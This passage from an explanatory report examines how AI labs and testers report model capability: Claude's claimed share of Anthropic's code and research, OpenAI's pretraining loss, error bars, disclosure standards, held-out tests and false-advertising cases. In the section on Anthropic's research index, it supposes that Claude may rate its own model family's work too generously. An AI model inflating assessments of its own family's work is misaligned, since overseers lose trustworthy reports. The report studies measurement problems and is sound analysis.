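So Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a lab can hand over to a model, especially if the job has to succeed 80% of the time. The ratio of 33 is much weaker evidence about the models themselves, because it combines any weakness on untidy work with the effects of impossible requests, different ways of measuring time and a conversion between indexes. Nobody outside the companies can separate these. Naam's complaint that Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI also seems fair.

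### Claude's share of the code and of the research

Anthropic's best-known number about itself, from its October 2026 prospectus, is that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company contributed in September. The prospectus also put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae reported both figures in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to count carefully because a false prospectus carries legal risk, but the cover states that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has passed judgment on the filing's accuracy.

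Readers can also easily mistake a share of code for a share of work. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. If Claude writes exactly 90% of them, the engineer still writes 450 lines, more than four times as many as before. Engineers at Anthropic say they mostly direct and review now, so probably either Claude's share is well above 90% or the method of crediting lines to people is generous. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the engineer to write no more by hand than in 2024.

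The volume of code can grow without much gain in useful work. Becker and colleagues avoided using it as a measure because AI may write longer code that does the same thing. Tests, generated files and one-off rewrites can also raise the count. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's capability progress roughly doubled. The estimate is uncertain, but it is far below a 45-fold increase.

Anthropic made a more ambitious estimate, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person. A 30-hour task that Claude leads therefore counts as much as 30 one-hour tasks that people lead.

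Claude's ratings help determine both the numerator and the trend, and a model may rate its own family's work too generously. The cut-off can also magnify small changes. If Claude's part in a group of similar tasks rose from 45% to 55%, all of them could move from "not led" to "led", and the index would jump although the division of labour had barely changed. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months may therefore exaggerate a real shift. To tell by how much, outsiders would need a sample of the tasks rated by people who don't work for Anthropic.

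The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% either. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work and includes supervised work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate and excludes any that needed help. A lab whose researchers delegate only easy tasks could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

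On 22 November OpenAI published a more technical measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this case it is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

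In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In their simplest form, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute drops get smaller as the loss falls. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

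The loss avoids several of the problems with benchmarks. It doesn't depend on a pass mark or on people's votes, and a lab can't improve it by allowing the model 1,024 attempts. Labs also use the loss to decide how to train their next model, so they would mostly mislead themselves by measuring it badly.

But the unseen text is OpenAI's own code, which outsiders don't have, so METR could analyse the published values but not remeasure the loss. Near-copies of the test code in the training data would artificially lower the loss. If the test text includes recent code that OpenAI's models wrote, newer models may also predict it more easily because they trained on similar output, rather than because they understand programming better. And nobody has established how much useful ability a given drop in loss adds, so "seven times faster" doesn't mean that models are becoming more capable seven times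 as fast.

The record also doesn't show what caused the change. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI said that people had come up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is consistent with AI speeding up pretraining research, but the evidence is again people's own judgment of how much AI has helped them.

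## Proposals for sounder public reporting

Most proposals for better reporting keep benchmark scores but change what labs publish with them, who runs the tests, or how long the tests stay in use. Testers and labs have tried several of these ideas, but seldom in the launch tables that most people see.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

The cheapest reform is to publish the uncertainty of each score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks:

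standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

95% interval = 80 ± 1.96 × 1.8, or about 76.5% to 83.5%

That interval is seven points wide, while the record on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task benchmark, rose only six points between August 2025 and February 2026.

The formula assumes the questions are independent. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 repositories, and a model that does well on one Django repair will probably do well on others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error. If it did the same here, the interval would run from 69.5% to 90.5%.

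To compare two models, checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because both models usually answer the same questions. Suppose model A passes 400 of the 500 tasks and model B passes 380:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 360 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 80 |

Both models answered the same 500 tasks, so their results can be paired task by task. Only one model got the answer right on 60 of the tasks, which gives A's 4-point lead a standard error of √((60/500 − 0.04²)/500), or about 1.5 points, and an interval from 1 to 7 points. A is probably better. If the scores had come from separate sets of questions, the interval would be ±5.1 points and the lead could be chance. Outsiders can make the paired calculation only if the tester publishes the result for every task.

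Many tests have too few questions to support the differences that people read into their scores. Miller calculates that, on plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true gap of three points four times out of five. On a test with 198 questions, having each model answer every question ten times reduces the smallest gap that a tester could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, but it also makes the computing bill ten times as high.

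Testers also have to say what the interval refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. If a model passes the same 400 tasks every time, there is no uncertainty about its accuracy on the test, but its accuracy on all similar questions is uncertain by ±3.5 points. When NIST analysed 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in accuracy on the test but not in accuracy on all similar questions. A headline about "coding ability" needs the wider interval, for all similar questions.

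Picking the model with the top score favours lucky models, and none of these intervals corrects for that. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect on 14 public leaderboards. The adjustment lowers the top score by more than a point on seven of them, and by as much as 3.9 points on a test of following instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models share first place with 79.2%, but the method puts 13 in the leading group. The method can't correct for versions that a lab tested and never submitted.

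Statistical software makes this easy. *evalci* (2026), for example, is a Python library that calculates intervals and paired comparisons from evaluation results. Miller, who works at Anthropic, credits Chatbot Arena with popularising intervals and notes that Meta included them in its Llama 3 report. But few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used intervals. Published error bars may also be too small. One study put the typical understatement at 40 to 60%, according to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

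Labs could also exploit error bars. A lab that trails a rival can run a test too small to separate their models and announce a statistical tie. Error bars reflect only sampling error, so narrow ones around a contaminated score make it look more trustworthy than it is.

### Disclosure of settings, variants and funding

Error bars also don't show that one model had 32 attempts at each question and its rival had one. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, labs should state how they prompted a model, how they sampled its answers ("Best-of-5", for instance), and whether it had tools, a scaffold or special fine-tuning. For full compliance, they must also state the limits on time or tokens. The same details would suit a launch table. If OpenAI had reported them when it announced o3's 25% on FrontierMath, they would have answered many of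 the questions about that score.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models to see how often published results include such details. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside testers had given 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had given none. The results come largely from leaderboards and existing databases, so the paper may have missed settings that a lab gives deep in a technical report, where most readers would miss them too.

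Their data also show how rarely anyone checks a score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold is the same for small tests and large ones.

Disclosing settings wouldn't reveal versions that a lab tested and discarded. Medical researchers face a similar problem, and many register trials before they begin so that they can't hide the disappointing ones. Reuel and colleagues' record has a space for a link to such a registration, but none of their 635 benchmarks had one. Arena still lets labs withhold their private variants' scores. A registration rule would be hard to enforce for public benchmarks, since a lab can run those in private as often as it likes. The rule would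 also have to define a variant, because labs save many intermediate versions of a model during training.

Funding is simpler to disclose. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AEF-1 standard requires AI evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under such a rule, Epoch AI would have had to disclose OpenAI's funding when it announced FrontierMath, or refuse a contract that forbade disclosure.

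Most of these standards are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 to choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes interpreting results and testing AI agents from its scope, although many of its practices also apply to agent testing. Those exclusions matter because coding agents produce many of the current headline scores.

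Funders and journals could require more disclosure. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) argues that India could require developers who receive substantial public computing support to report scores on a specified set of tests, along with the test version, prompts and tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) suggests that journals ask researchers for three core disclosures at submission. It found only six papers that met its checklist, even within a limited scope. It also warns that researchers whose grants don't pay for access to the best models can't test them properly, which could leave the field to a few rich groups with ties to industry.

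Labs already publish model cards, which describe a model and its test results, but they choose much of what goes into them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a company satisfies formal metrics without making its product much safer. A lab could do the same with capability scores by completing every required field while still choosing the tests. Outside testers can catch some of this. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that researchers have reported lower scores on certain benchmarks than the models' developers did.

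### Held-out tests and who pays for them

A lab can't train on questions it has never seen, so many reformers want independent bodies to run tests on secret questions. NIST started a program of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST then runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

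The program is still small, having begun with three tests and results from one model, although NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and video events, which are very different from the general coding and mathematics covered in launch tables. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to others.

Keeping a test secret prevents its answers from leaking directly into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions, as OpenAI's auditors did with SWE-bench Verified. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes a compromise for tests that regulators rely on. The tester would publish the range of difficulty, the question writers' credentials and pay, any checks for contamination and the date of the last major update, but not necessarily the questions in use. Writing good questions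 also takes a lot of time, and the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent at least three working years on them in total.

Labs can also make a secret test less reliable. A lab that lets outsiders use a model only through its own servers receives the questions as soon as the test begins, and the tester has to trust any promise it may make not to keep them. If a lab can submit 20 versions and learn every score, it can also pick the luckiest version without seeing the questions. A tester can limit this kind of selection by allowing only a few submissions.

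Paying for independent testing is the harder problem, because the labs have the money and the models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that AI companies control the terms of most independent testing, and that evaluators often have too little money, information and time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Disputes over publishing findings have already cast doubt on the independence of this work.

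*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for these assessments. Evaluators should have full editorial control, declare their interests, and accept no payment that depends on the outcome. METR took no money for its study of Anthropic, yet the company could redact the evidence. Editorial control therefore seems at least as important as the source of funding.

Borrowing the rules of financial auditing would only partly help. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of interests, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a client, and limits on selling the client other services. But according to the paper, auditors probably couldn't keep their income from each client below the usual dependence thresholds of 10% or 15%, because there are so few leading AI companies. An auditor with five equal clients would earn 20% of its income from each.

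A large buyer could also pay for evaluations, since it loses money if it relies on a misleading score. The US government has taken a step towards this. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI products when federal agencies buy them. Private buyers have less reason to publish what they learn, because their competitors would benefit for free.

### Checks on what a test measures

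An independently run test with narrow error bars can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers and found that 78% defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In a checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability, separate it from unrelated skills such as formatting answers correctly, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.

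Designers can follow such a checklist and still produce a test that measures something else, so the results need checking too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. Two reasoning tests should agree more closely with each other than with a knowledge test, but tests of different concepts often agreed as closely as tests of the same concept. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept.

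BBQ, a question-answering test, is meant to measure social bias, but models' accuracy on it correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test included in recent commercial releases, so a lab could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

Desai and colleagues chose models ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. A far larger model tends to do better on almost everything, which raises all the correlations. Ranking only the ten best models, which are the ones that compete for headlines, might separate reasoning from knowledge more clearly.

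This kind of check is expensive for the designer of a single test. The study used up to 1,000 questions per benchmark and involved nearly three million model answers. Desai and colleagues have released the data, so a designer could compare a new test with the existing ones by running the same models on it. A designer who wanted a flattering result could still choose which existing tests to use in the comparison. A conference or journal could prevent that by naming those tests in advance.

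### Planned retirement and chained scores

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified only after its audit found serious faults. A benchmark's makers could instead announce at the start when they will replace it, for example after a year or once the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Testers seldom even announce that a benchmark is out of date. In Reuel and colleagues' record of 635 benchmarks, the field for whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded was empty for every one.

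A rule fixed in advance would also make the retirement of benchmarks harder to manipulate. A company that decides when to drop a test can drop it when a rival leads. OpenAI stood to gain both times it abandoned a coding benchmark. But a fixed date can end a useful series of results early and force the benchmark's makers to pay for new questions before they need them.

Replacing a benchmark breaks the trend line. Statistical offices have the same problem with consumer prices when shops stop selling a product. They can price the old product and its replacement in the same month, and use the ratio between the two prices to join the series. A benchmark's makers could similarly run the same models on the old and new versions and use the results to link the scores.

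Cognition's two versions of FrontierCode show how difficult it would be to chain scores across benchmark versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, so each point on the new version is worth 1.2 old ones. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, which makes each new point worth 2.5. A new model that scores 50% on version 2.0 would get a chained score of 60 if Opus 5.5 provides the link, and 125 if Kimi K3 does. A chained index can go above 100, but the two results would imply very different amounts of progress.

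Averaging the ratios of many models would make the link less arbitrary, as long as the tester names the models beforehand. The Epoch Capabilities Index links its tests in a similar way. Chaining still carries old errors forward. If models had memorised part of the old test, their scores on the new one would fall partly for that reason, but chaining would count the whole fall as extra difficulty.

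### Cost and reliability beside the score

A table that lists cost and reliability next to accuracy gives buyers information they need. Suppose two AI agents each complete 70% of tasks. One always succeeds on the same 70 tasks in 100, while the other has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If both attempt every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70 tasks and the second on about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). An employer could give the first agent the work it handles well, but would have to check everything the second one did.

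Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of testing. It divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request, whether it knows when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability, which combines the first three parts, improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

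Their method needs five runs of every task, plus further runs with altered prompts and simulated technical faults. It is also sensitive to mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Removing tasks with known grading errors made almost every agent appear better at predicting its own failures.

ARC Prize already lists costs beside scores, and METR reports time horizons at two success rates. But the extra numbers also give marketing teams more to choose from, and reporters have mostly quoted the longer of METR's two horizons.

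### Results from actual use

Labs could also publish quarterly figures on how often their models finish real work without help. OpenAI and Google have released such figures about their own research, though on no fixed schedule. These figures would be the most direct check on a benchmark that overstates practical ability, but they are easy to distort, for instance if staff change what they delegate.

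A lab could publish a success rate for each type of task, and an overall rate based on a mix of tasks that it keeps fixed from one quarter to the next. Changes in the mix of tasks customers bring would then not affect the overall rate. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in a young country and an old one, by calculating what each rate would be if both countries had the same mix of ages. An outside auditor could also regrade a random sample of tasks, which would show whether the lab defines success too generously without exposing every customer's files.

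Government guidance is at an early stage. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release, including through field studies and incident records. In August it released a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon framework, for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations would use it to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital might learn more from its own assessment than from any leaderboard, but journalists couldn't use the results to rank models because another hospital would measure something different.

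### Laws against misleading claims

Consumer law already applies to some performance claims about AI. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a company called Workado of misleading customers about its software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%, little better than chance. The FTC said the company had trained its model to classify only academic writing. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the complaint alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it at the time.

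Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3-0, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of such a product without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file four annual compliance reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for reliable evidence about an AI product is still unsettled. The firm expects companies to need information about how they trained and tested the model.

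In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI summaries of patients' records. The company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 in 100,000, which are the same rate. To support a rate that low, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding an error, because zero errors in n cases leaves a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. The state's attorney general found the figures likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the agreement was not a financial settlement. If Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark in future, it must disclose what the metric means (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

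Both companies made specific claims about a product for a particular job. A general benchmark score is harder to challenge, because the score is usually real and the misleading part is what readers infer from it. The bar exam percentile is closer to the Workado case. If a regulator had asked OpenAI for its evidence in March 2023, the company would have had to say which group of candidates it had compared its model with. The threat of legal action could also make claims vaguer, since "our most capable model yet" is much harder to disprove than a percentage.

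Branford and Kraft point out that the EU's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. The law defines that category largely by use, such as screening job applicants, so the requirement would not normally cover the table of benchmark scores published when a general chatbot launches.

Voluntary standards might gain some legal force through advertising. Under a NIST draft meant to become an international standard, compliance is voluntary, but a claim to conform is valid only if the work meets the document's requirements. A lab that falsely advertised its scores as conforming to a reporting standard would be making a factual claim that a regulator could check.

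### The case for a single number

Most people who use test results have little time, and they will summarise a long table somehow. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said policymakers need clear takeaways. If a tester publishes 12 measures without a summary, a reporter may count how many each model wins or quote the most surprising result.

Miller's invented example shows how badly an improvised summary can fail. A model called Dreadnought beats its rival, Galleon, on two tests out of three, and by slightly larger margins than Galleon's on the third. Most readers would choose Dreadnought. These are the paired comparisons:

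| Test | Leader | Lead in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Galleon | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | Dreadnought | 3.1 | −1.0 to 7.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | Dreadnought | 2.7 | −0.7 to 6.1 |

Only Galleon's lead is clearly more than chance. Unlike a count of wins, a summary that gave less weight to noisier tests would take this into account.

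Work by Desai and colleagues gives some further support for reporting single numbers. If tests of different abilities rank models in much the same order, averaging their scores loses less information than the tests' names suggest. This holds best for broad comparisons between weak and strong models, but an average could easily have hidden how far Kimi K3 trailed at hacking.

A summary score can also show the results behind it. NIST is developing an index that does this for ARIA, its program for testing how AI systems perform in realistic conditions. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the index combines experts' ratings with feedback from human testers in a tree, so readers can start from the total and look at the results beneath it. In its report on the pilot, NIST says it still has to work out how to include the uncertainty of those results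 in the total.

A well-designed metric may attract more pressure than a poor one, because more people trust it. Branford and Kraft argue that better measurement alone won't solve the problem, since labs use benchmarks for marketing and prestige as well as for research. But an evaluator that publishes a score's components and their weights, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least lets others recalculate the total.
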